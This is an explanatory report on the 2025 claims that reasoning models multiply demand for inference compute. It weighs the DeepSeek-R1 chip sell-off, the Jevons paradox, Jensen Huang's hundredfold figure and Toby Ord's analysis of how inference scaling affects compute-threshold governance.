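# The 2025 claims that reasoning models multiply the demand for inference compute

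## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over chip demand, January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through problems step by step. It came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming, reportedly at a fraction of their cost. The release started a dispute over whether cheap models like R1 would reduce or increase demand for AI chips.

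A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it by adjusting its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, which shifts its weights towards producing more of them. Inference means running a model without changing its weights, for instance to answer a user. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone asks the model something. Both need AI chips, and engineers measure the computation each uses in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

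### What a reasoning model spends

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses many more tokens. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. For each question, the training software drew 16 attempts from the model, checked the final answers by rule (for programming tasks, by running test cases) and scored each attempt against the group's average. Training then made the above-average attempts more likely. The reward depended only on correctness and format, but the answers still grew longer, and the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 needed further rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read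 and mixed Chinese and English.

On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without R1's reasoning training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, about a twelfth as many. When DeepSeek let GPT-4o try each problem 16 times and took the majority answer, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than R1, but its score barely rose. The twelvefold difference in tokens per attempt applies to competition mathematics, and the multiple for everyday traffic depends on what people ask. R1 used more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest problems in the set, under 7,000 on the simple ones, and fewer than 100 on a question like 1+1.

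Three factors determine how much computation a model's users cause:

**inference compute = requests × tokens per request × operations per token**

A model uses about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition, for each active parameter. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only 37 billion of them. That makes roughly 74 billion FLOP per token and 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP for the average competition answer. This estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows as answers get longer. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training R1's base model took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 would use that much again in about 4.5 billion answers of its usual competition length, or some 55 billion answers of GPT-4o's length.

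The parties to the dispute focused on different quantities. Investors who sold chip shares focused on operations per token, which DeepSeek had cut, and on the cost of training. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied with an argument about the number of requests. In March, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, based his argument on tokens per request and cited a hundredfold increase. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued about training compute, which is not part of the identity.

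### The sell-off and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. A week later its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% down. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that the $589 billion loss in market value was the largest any company had suffered in one day. Shares fell across the supply chain. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, listed drops of over 19% at the chip company Broadcom, more than 15% at the manufacturer TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML, which builds TSMC's machines. Among American power companies, Constellation lost a fifth of its value and Vistra more than a quarter. Their shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need the electricity.

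Much of the alarm rested on a reported budget of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, which Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, compared with the $100 million OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4. The smaller figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers only the training of V3, the base model on which DeepSeek built R1. That training took 2.788 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips in question), which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the sum excludes all prior research and all trial runs on architectures, algorithms or data. It also excludes the extra training for R1, which the company put at 147,000 GPU hours and which would add only $294,000.

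The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, so it was wrong to compare it with American companies' total spending. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, and said that Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On those figures, the gap in training cost between the two models was less than tenfold. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the American models of a year before. A model eight times cheaper was therefore on trend. These are a competitor's rough estimates, but they are plausible without any secret information from DeepSeek.

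The bearish argument was that if a laboratory can train and run a good model on fewer chips, the industry has ordered too many, whatever the exact saving. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, an economics column of April 2025, separates two worries: that the data centres of Microsoft, Google and Meta were worth less than they had cost, and that sales forecasts for Nvidia and its suppliers were too high. Both follow if the amount of work people want from AI stays roughly the same. R1 was a poor basis for that assumption, since it used twelve times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same problems. Nvidia made a similar point on the day itself, when it praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", the industry's term for using more computation to answer a question.

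The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) points out that the valuations of the large technology companies also assumed monopoly-like profits from AI, which a cheap rival threatens however many chips the industry buys. Some of the selling may have reflected only that threat to profits, rather than lower expected demand for chips.

### Two replies

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted his reply on 27 January, beginning "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient, its use would soar until it was "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, so he had good reason to want people to interpret the news that way.

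The Jevons paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it in *The Coal Question* (1865). Many people in Britain then feared that the country would run out of coal, and optimists answered that better steam engines would stretch the supply. Jevons called this "a confusion of ideas". More efficient engines make power cheaper, so factories find more uses for it and build more engines. The extra demand offsets at least some of the coal saved, which economists call rebound. It can also exceed the saving, so that total coal consumption rises, and only this outcome is the Jevons paradox. Digitopoly objects to the name because the result is counterintuitive but not contradictory.

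Amodei makes a different argument, which does not depend on customer demand. He says that more training improves models fairly steadily. In his illustration, a $10 million model might solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model 60%. If an engineer found a way to double what each unit of computation achieves, the laboratory could train its 40% model for $5 million and keep the rest. Amodei holds that it would instead spend the whole saving on training a more capable model, because such a model is worth so much, and that only its budget would limit it. He expected DeepSeek's methods to spread soon to the American laboratories, which would go on spending billions and get better models for the money. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

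A laboratory that keeps its budget and spends it on a better model needs as many chips as before. This counters the prediction that chip demand will fall, but it gives Nvidia no growth. Demand grows only if efficiency makes training so attractive that laboratories raise their budgets. Amodei believes this happens too, and can point to years in which costs fell while budgets rose. That record fits his account, but it would look much the same if investors had been putting more money into AI each year for other reasons.

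### The Jevons argument in numbers

Whether Nadella's reply works depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, here *e*: with an elasticity of 1, a 1% cut in price raises the quantity that people buy by about 1%. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor *g*, so that each token of a given quality takes 1/*g* of the computation it took before. Suppose also that the price falls by the same factor and that *e* is constant. Customers then buy *g*^*e* times as many tokens. Each needs 1/*g* of the computation, so total compute changes by

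***g*^*e* ÷ *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)**

For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Elasticity *e* | Tokens used | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.3 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Whether demand for computation rises or falls depends on whether *e* is above or below 1. In the top row, the use of AI more than triples, yet the industry needs less than a third as much computation as before. Nadella's post predicted that use would skyrocket. Read literally, that prediction is compatible with the top row, and so with a decade of poor results for Nvidia.

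The formula's assumptions also favor the paradox. If sellers keep part of the saving, so that a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the price only fivefold, an elasticity of 1.5 raises compute by about 12% instead of 220%. Other costs matter even more. Suppose tokens make up half the cost of a task, and paying an employee to check the output makes up the other half. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the price of tokens to a tenth, the whole task becomes only 45% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5 for such tasks, demand for them would rise to about two and a half times its old level, and compute would fall to a quarter of its old level.

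The Jevons paradox holds only in some markets. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to automated evaluation in companies, warns that the analogy "should not be converted into a law" and lists substitution and complementary costs among the factors that decide the outcome. Even *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), which argues that cheaper computation has always led to heavier use, lists elastic demand as a precondition. The Kent Clark Center doubted that AI met this condition. It argued that not every good is like coal in the nineteenth century and called the idea that demand would soar far enough "at best, questionable".

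That judgement was made without data. The best measurement of how demand responds to price came in December 2025, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). They studied what businesses buy through Microsoft's cloud service Azure and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same model at different prices, so the economists measured how many tokens each host gained or lost as prices changed from day to day. They found an elasticity just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise compute use by about a quarter. But the figure is for one model at one host, and it includes customers who switch from other hosts, which doesn't add to total demand. The whole market should therefore respond less, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect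 is unlikely there in the short run.

The short-run elasticity estimates are preliminary and do not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. They also cover too short a period to test Jevons's argument, since factories took years to find new uses for rotary power, and companies cannot design new products around cheaper tokens within a week. Long-run elasticity could well be higher, but nobody has measured it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1 for the market as a whole, but this comes from a simulated 50% price cut, in which buyers' responses follow from the equations the modellers chose.

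### Cheaper tokens and better models

Since 2025 people have often pointed to growing use of AI as proof that Nadella was right. For example, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled in little more than half a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". The article also cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%.

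The price cut almost certainly did not cause all of that growth. If it had, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above anything Demirer and colleagues found. Economists distinguish a movement along a demand curve, where people buy more of the same thing because it costs less, from a shift of the curve, where they want more of it at any given price. Jevons described a movement along the curve. The curve shifts when a new model can do work that its predecessor could not, and Bain's explanation is largely of this kind: companies upgraded to newer models instead of keeping the old ones and saving money, and each query took more tokens as AI agents became able to handle complex tasks.

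The marketplace data support the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the original GPT-4's performance had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat through 2025 because they kept moving to better models. A lower price per token therefore does not explain why they used many more tokens.

R1 both lowered the price of tokens and made customers want more of them at any given price, which is part of why the dispute was so confused. If its tokens cost a tenth of what a rival charged but its answers were twelve times as long, a hard mathematics problem would cost about 20% more than with the rival, and the customer would be paying extra for a better chance of a correct solution. In the formula, a shift in demand multiplies the result. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency alone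 would cut compute to about a third. If better models also made customers want a little over three times as many tokens at any given price, demand for compute would return to its original level. A forecast of chip sales based on this formula therefore has to predict how useful the models will become, which can't be inferred from Jevons's example of coal.

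## Jensen Huang's claim of a hundredfold increase, March 2025

On 18 March 2025, seven weeks after the R1 sell-off, Jensen Huang gave the keynote in San Jose at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference. He said that "almost the entire world got it wrong" about how much computation AI would need. Reasoning models, and agents that plan and use software tools, had raised the amount to "easily a hundred times more than we thought we needed this time last year", he said (transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia’s race to win the Super Bowl of AI*, presented this as Huang's answer to the investors who had sold Nvidia's shares, and noted that such growth would increase the company's revenue.

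Huang compared the computation needed with the amount previously expected, but he gave no figure for either and did not say whose expectation he meant. Measurements of actual use therefore cannot show whether he was right, because use could have grown a hundredfold as planned or stayed flat while forecasts rose. His reasons are easier to check because they concern how much computation a reasoning model does on a single request.

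### Two routes to a hundred

Huang reached the number in two ways, according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. A reasoning model might generate 100 times as many tokens, because it works in steps, tries several approaches and checks its own answer. Or it might generate only 10 times as many but have to produce them 10 times faster so that users don't lose patience, which also gives a factor of 100.

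A slide on the first route in *GTC 2025 AI* (_ksasaki, 2025) compares an ordinary answer of 100 tokens with a reasoned one of about 10,000, with the conclusion "100X cost". A hundred tokens is roughly 75 words, which is very short for an answer to a hard problem.

Huang also said that training a model with reinforcement learning generates "trillions and trillions" of tokens, because the model attempts millions of problems hundreds of times each, and every attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A slide in _ksasaki's deck gives an example with 100 topics, a million questions per topic, 100 answers per question and 10,000 tokens per answer. The total is 100 trillion tokens, seven times what Meta used to pre-train its Llama 3 model. The model has to run to produce these attempts, so a laboratory pays for a great deal of inference before any customer uses the model.

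The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are round numbers for a hypothetical training run. DeepSeek reports that R1's extra training took about a twentieth of the GPU hours needed to train its base model. Laboratories could use far more compute for this stage than DeepSeek did, but neither of the ways Huang arrives at a hundredfold increase includes it.

### The wedding seating plan

As evidence for the longer answers, Huang showed two models trying to seat guests around a wedding table while accounting for traditions, camera angles and family feuds. The older model answered quickly, in 439 tokens, and got it wrong. R1 tried different arrangements, checked its work and found a correct one after about 8,600 tokens. That is about 20 times as many, a fifth of the increase that the first route requires. Huang called the problem "very simple" and said that a few more variables would make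 it much harder, so a larger ratio is possible on other problems.

The ratio depends mostly on the older model. In Nvidia's two examples and in DeepSeek's test on competition mathematics, the reasoning model writes roughly the same amount:

| Comparison | Older model, tokens | Reasoning model, tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide in _ksasaki's deck | 100 | about 10,000 | 100 |
| Wedding demonstration | 439 | about 8,600 | 20 |
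| Competition mathematics, GPT-4o and R1 | 711 | 8,793 | 12 |

The hundredfold figure comes from assuming an answer of 100 tokens. Both real comparisons come out much lower.

Nvidia also claimed a larger multiple for computation than for tokens. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports the company's figures as 20 times more tokens and 150 times more compute. IN2P3's *Keynote*, a set of notes on a French physics institute's website, gives the same figures next to the demonstration. Huang explained on stage that R1 was the more complex model, but he called the other model only "the last generation language model", so the exact number of operations is uncertain. The other model was plausibly a dense one, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the reference model in Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*.

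At 2 FLOP per active parameter, such a model would use 140 billion FLOP per token and about 6 × 10^13 FLOP for its 439-token answer. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would use about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP for its 8,600 tokens. That is about 10 times as much, because R1 generates 20 times as many tokens but each takes only about half the compute.

This count would give 150 only if the older model had about 5 billion active parameters. The count omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, but in an answer of under 9,000 tokens that work is far too small to close a fifteenfold gap. Huang did not explain the 150. Counting all 671 billion of R1's parameters would give a ratio of about 190, so Nvidia may have based its figure on the size of the whole model, which matters for memory, rather than on the amount of arithmetic.

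### What faster answers cost

Huang's second route needs only 10 times as many tokens, which is within the range of the real comparisons. Its other factor, speed, doesn't change the amount of arithmetic a model performs for an answer, but faster answers require more hardware because of the way chips generate text.

To produce one token, the chips must read the model's active weights from memory, but they do fairly little arithmetic with them. An operator can use each read for many users by batching, which means generating the next token for all of them at the same time. Small batches leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle, but with bigger batches each step takes longer, so every user's text appears more slowly. In Nvidia's simulations of its newest hardware, batches shrink from 3,072 requests to 2 as the speed per user rises (NVIDIA, 2025).

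Huang gave figures for this on Hopper, the chip generation that most Nvidia customers owned at the time. A data centre drawing one megawatt could produce about 2.5 million tokens a second if it batched heavily and its users were willing to wait. To give each user about 100 tokens a second, the same data centre could produce only 100,000 in total. Each token then takes up 25 times as much hardware, although the number of operations per token is unchanged. The second route is therefore reasonable as a claim about how many chips companies need, but not as a claim about "the amount of computation", the phrase Huang used. Even the number of extra chips needed for a tenfold gain in speed depends on the speed at which an operator starts.

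This route to a hundredfold increase also assumes that people will wait no longer for a reasoned answer than for an ordinary one. At 100 tokens a second, the older model's seating plan would take 4.4 seconds and R1's would take 86. To match the older model's time, R1 would have to generate nearly 2,000 tokens a second for each user, and Nvidia's charts stop at 600. In practice, many users accept the delay. Huang himself described in the same speech how much he enjoyed having an AI write a research report, for which it read 94 websites. In *GTC 2025 recap*, Lockwood (2025), an attendee from high-performance computing, calls both factors of ten, for tokens and for speed, "completely made up". That criticism is fair for the speed factor but too harsh for the token factor, since the measured ratios were 12 and 20.

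### Forty times Hopper

Huang was also selling a way to meet the extra demand. NVIDIA's closing slide lists "Reasoning 100X One-Shot" together with "Blackwell 40X Hopper", Blackwell being the chip generation that was then replacing Hopper. Both figures account for speed per user as well as the number of tokens, so dividing one by the other is roughly fair. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 Keynote Live Coverage* (2025) points out that the 40-fold gain is for data centres of equal power. A company that switched all its requests to reasoning models and all its chips from Hopper to Blackwell would then need 2.5 times as much power, if the number of requests stayed the same.

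Nvidia's earnings from the increase would depend on the price of the new chips, which the charts leave out. Lockwood argues that the charts seem to justify a much higher price, and that Huang was addressing investors rather than engineers. Huang certainly wanted customers to upgrade. He said that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

The fortyfold gain is itself doubtful. It comes from simulations of R1 with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, and with shorter texts the gain was 25-fold. Lockwood objects that Nvidia multiplied total throughput by speed per user, so a system about six times better at each would score 40. Huang told the audience to maximise "the product of X and Y", and the slides also support the objection. They give a "productivity" of 12 billion for a 100-megawatt Blackwell data centre, or 120 million per megawatt, but the chart for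 the same test goes up to only 1 million tokens a second per megawatt. The 12 billion therefore cannot be a count of tokens per second, although Huang described the corresponding Hopper figure that way.

Blackwell's gain over Hopper is smaller when both run at the same speed per user. Lockwood reads one of the charts as showing about 2 million tokens a second per megawatt for Hopper and 9.2 million for Blackwell, a factor of 4.6. Elsewhere NVIDIA reports 10 times the throughput per megawatt for reasoning models such as R1, and a gain of just over 3 times for a Blackwell server over one with H200 chips, a late version of Hopper. With a tenfold gain, Blackwell could handle a tenfold rise in operations, such as the one estimated for the wedding problem, without using more power.

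### A hard question, an average request or total demand

The hundredfold increase could apply to a single hard question, to the average request or to all requests combined. For a hard question, the demonstration supports about 20 times as many tokens and perhaps 10 times as many operations. A hundredfold increase is believable for harder problems, or where the older model would have answered very briefly.

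Most requests are unlike the wedding-seating puzzle, so the increase in tokens for the average request could be much smaller. If a tenth of requests needed 20 times as many tokens and the rest were unchanged, the average would rise by a factor of 2.9. To test software that assigns requests to chips, Nvidia used 100,000 real requests to R1. A slide in _ksasaki's deck gives their average length as 4,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. That output is less than a tenth as long as R1's output for the seating puzzle and less than twice as long as the older model's. The sample may not be typical, but it is better evidence about ordinary use than one chosen puzzle.

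Reasoning also increases total compute by a smaller factor when the input is long. A model processes the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, using a similar number of operations for each. If it reads 4,000 tokens and its answer grows from 80 tokens to 800, the total number of tokens processed rises by 18%, from 4,080 to 4,800.

Huang's wording fits total demand best, since he spoke of the computation that "we need". Total demand also depends on the number of requests, which a demonstration with one prompt can't measure, so he relied on sales figures for this. The four largest American cloud companies had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024, their peak year for that generation, and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs so far in 2025. According to NVIDIA's slide, each Blackwell chip counts as two GPUs, so the number of chips had risen from 1.3 million to 1.8 million. The newer chips are much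 more powerful, and these companies also buy them for training, so the figures show strong demand but can't confirm a hundredfold increase in inference.

### A million times, March 2026

A year later, in his keynote on 16 March 2026, Huang gave a far larger number. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he said that the computation needed for the work AI does had risen roughly 10,000 times in two years, and that usage had "probably" risen 100 times. He multiplied the two and concluded that demand for computation had grown a millionfold. He attributed the change to reasoning models and then to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads files, writes programs, tests them and tries again. NVIDIA's news report on the speech (2026) quotes him as saying that the millionfold growth took place "over the last few years", so the period is uncertain.

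Huang's 2026 figures describe something different from his 2025 figure, so they do not update it. In 2025 he compared the need for compute with what people had expected, and his reasons concerned the work per request. In 2026 he described growth over time and included the number of requests, so he was now clearly talking about total demand. He gave no example from which a listener could derive the 10,000, and he presented the million as a belief, adding, "It is the feeling that we all have."

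The amount of computation carried out cannot have grown a millionfold. Even if only 1% of the world's AI chips had been doing inference in early 2024, and chips had since become 40 times as productive, that growth would have required 250 times as many chips as the world had in early 2024. Huang may have meant unmet demand, since he said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn more if they could get more capacity. He gave no estimate of how much more they could sell.

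## Toby Ord on where compute goes and what it means for governance, February to October 2025

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) on 13 February, a month before Huang's keynote. In it he considered what would happen to AI regulation if companies put their extra computation into running models instead of building them. In October the research centre GovAI published his revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

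Ord's premise was that making pre-trained models larger no longer improved them as much as it once had. Unnamed employees of leading laboratories had told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, perhaps because good training text was running out. Court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a Russian repository of copyrighted books, because the company could not reach GPT-4's level otherwise. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this account was "somewhat disputed". In February, his scenario assumed that pre-trained models would remain stuck near GPT-4's level, and by October he had changed that to GPT-5's.

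Inference offered another way to improve models. Ord estimates that using 10 times more of it on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In February he gave a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference**

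By this rule, ten times more inference is worth about five times more pre-training.

### Paying once or paying every time

Ord thinks where the new inference goes matters more than whether pre-training has stalled. Inference-at-deployment answers users' requests, so its cost grows with every customer. Inference-during-training produces data inside the laboratory that models then learn from, and the company pays for it once.

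An appendix to both versions compares the costs. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens and then gives *d* answers of *I* tokens each, total computation is roughly

***C* ≈ *ND* + post-training + *dNI***

Ord's round numbers for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these numbers, deployment has used more compute than pre-training after 10 billion answers. His formula leaves out constants. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and inference takes about 2, so 30 billion is closer. Ord says commercial frontier models usually pass this point.

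Once deployment uses most of the compute, making every answer ten times longer raises total compute nearly tenfold. Using ten times as much compute for pre-training raises the total only about threefold, because developers usually split the increase between data and parameters, so the model grows about threefold. A company with many customers would therefore prefer the larger training run, if larger training runs still worked. If they don't, each customer needs more chips, as Huang predicted.

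### Fewer copies at a higher price

After training a model, a laboratory can run it on the same chips. Amodei has estimated that this would allow "millions" of copies. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the chips support 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Ord concludes that a model that needs this much inference could take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable pre-trained one.

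That figure is too low by Ord's own rule. A hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training, which would make the rival model five times larger, and each of its tokens would take five times as much compute. The right figure is about 5%, which would still greatly reduce how much a new model could do on its first day.

The first human-level systems would also cost more to run. In the interview, Ord supposed that a transformative model needs 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. An hour of its work might cost $1 if the extra computation went into pre-training, but $10,000 if it went into inference. Few employers would pay that, but governments and safety researchers could study the system before it changed the economy. He suggested that a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the money even at $1 million an hour.

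This delay would probably be short. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks was falling by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, $10,000 becomes $1 in a little over two years, compared with four years at the interviewer's rough figure of tenfold a year. Ord warns that prices will eventually stop falling, possibly while such a system is still too expensive for most work.

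Ord expects that high running costs would leave more room for small competitors, because a few giants tend to dominate markets where development is expensive but each extra customer costs little to serve. He also agreed with his interviewer that more of the profit might go to the makers of scarce chips. The quality users got would depend on how much they could pay. OpenAI was already charging ten times its usual subscription price for access to the most inference.

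### Stolen weights and scattered chips

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it, so theft saves much less if most of the cost comes from running the model. The same applies to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, so Ord expected both theft and open release to matter less. In October he qualified this with "somewhat" and added an exception for people who want only a few answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. They don't need to run a model at scale, and inference scaling makes more models good enough for them.

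Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat that exception as a main concern in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI. They cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini with the help of a new inference technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. If open models can catch up this way, someone with bad intentions can avoid the safeguards on proprietary ones. Ord's reassurance holds for uses that need thousands of copies of a model, such as replacing a workforce. For a single dangerous task, Goemans and colleagues have the better argument, though they accept that the underlying model still limits what extra inference can achieve.

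Inference also depends less on location. Training works best with all the chips in one place, which can require a dedicated power plant. Inference can run in many smaller data centres, especially when a company has ten copies attempt a problem separately and picks the best answer. If companies spread their chips out this way, governments would find it harder to spot new models by watching the largest sites and would lose the bargaining power that comes from approving power plants.

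In October Ord added that export controls on chips would probably become less effective, as would rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are. The point about export controls is doubtful, because spreading chips over many sites doesn't reduce the number needed, and a country short of chips couldn't run as many copies of a model that depends on heavy inference. Ord's own argument about stolen weights relies on the same limit. In the interview he was more hopeful about customer checks, which he thought might still give governments some control.

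### Models below the legal line

Training-compute thresholds let regulators impose rules on only a few powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, as did an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's line, that gets 10,000 times more inference. Its equivalent in training compute depends on the exchange rate:

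| Ten times more inference is worth | The model performs as if trained with |
|---|---|
| 3 times more pre-training | about 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 times more (the 0.7 rule) | about 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 times more | 10^28 FLOP |

Ord gives the result as 10^27. Even the lowest estimate is well above the EU's threshold and about equal to California's. He points out that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

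Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. In February Ord wrote that the existing rules aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the amount of inference depends on how a model is used. Heavy use could also escape notice, because on the numbers in his appendix, one answer with a million times the usual tokens would take about a thirty-thousandth of the computation spent on pre-training.

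The main objection to Ord's example is that the gains from using more tokens level off. Ruiloba Portilla compared published test results for models trained with different amounts of computation. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. This is a 14-fold difference, though Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold. Both figures fit Ord's estimate, so the disagreement is about the range over which training and inference compute can be traded at that rate. Scores levelled off in every half-year period studied, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

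These results make a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 look unlikely, but they are not conclusive. The data are sparse, mostly concern science and mathematics, and don't cover the method of generating many attempts and filtering them. On most of the tests, the number of tokens that models could use before their performance levelled off also rose over time. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, an institute whose proposed treaty on AI depends on compute thresholds.

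A model trained with slightly less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs far less extra inference to match one at the threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. By Ord's rule, a model trained with that much compute needs only four to five times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, well under the twelvefold gap in tokens between GPT-4o and R1. A plateau after several tenfold increases in inference therefore does little to stop models just below the threshold from matching those at it.

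In October, Ord kept his example but drew a milder conclusion from it. In February he had written that inference-at-deployment would "derail" governance by thresholds. In the revised version he writes that it could "potentially undermine" such measures, and he changed the first word of a heading from "Breaking" to "Complicate". He gives three reasons for keeping thresholds: heavily trained models benefit from inference too, the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training, and inference techniques plateau. These are good reasons to expect a threshold to catch the most powerful models, but they give less assurance about a weaker model that becomes dangerous at one task. In the interview, Ord said of the problem, "I personally don't think it's possible to overcome it."

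### Iterated distillation and amplification

The simplest way for companies to use the extra inference during training is to make better training text. A reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, software checks them, and the best go into the next pre-training run. Ord thinks this matters fairly little for governance, since it would mostly let pre-training grow again.

He is more concerned about iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to produce at once the answers it could previously reach only with a lot of inference. DeepMind used the method in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go:

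1. The first network, M0, takes a board position and estimates which moves a skilled player would choose and who will win. It starts with random weights, so its estimates are worthless.
2. Two copies of M0 play 25,000 games. A search program consults the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies. This is the amplification: play improves, but each move takes much more computation.
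3. Further training adjusts the network to predict the moves found by the search and the results of the games. This is the distillation. The new network, M1, plays better than M0 when neither uses search.
4. The process starts again with M1, whose better estimates make the search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to nil. It levelled off after 40 days and about 1,160 rounds, when the network could learn nothing more from the search. It reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, the level of a professional. It could play this well with little computation because DeepMind had done the heavy computation during training.

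To apply the method to a language model, a laboratory would have a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and then repeat both steps. R1's training did not include the second step, and its answers grew longer. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run, but the process might stall at once or need a larger model every time. A game of Go has a clear winner, and software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, but most other work has no such test. Ord put the chance that the method works exactly as described at perhaps 10%, and thought that something similar had a "substantial" chance of working. In October he added that no laboratory was yet known to have succeeded with it on language models.

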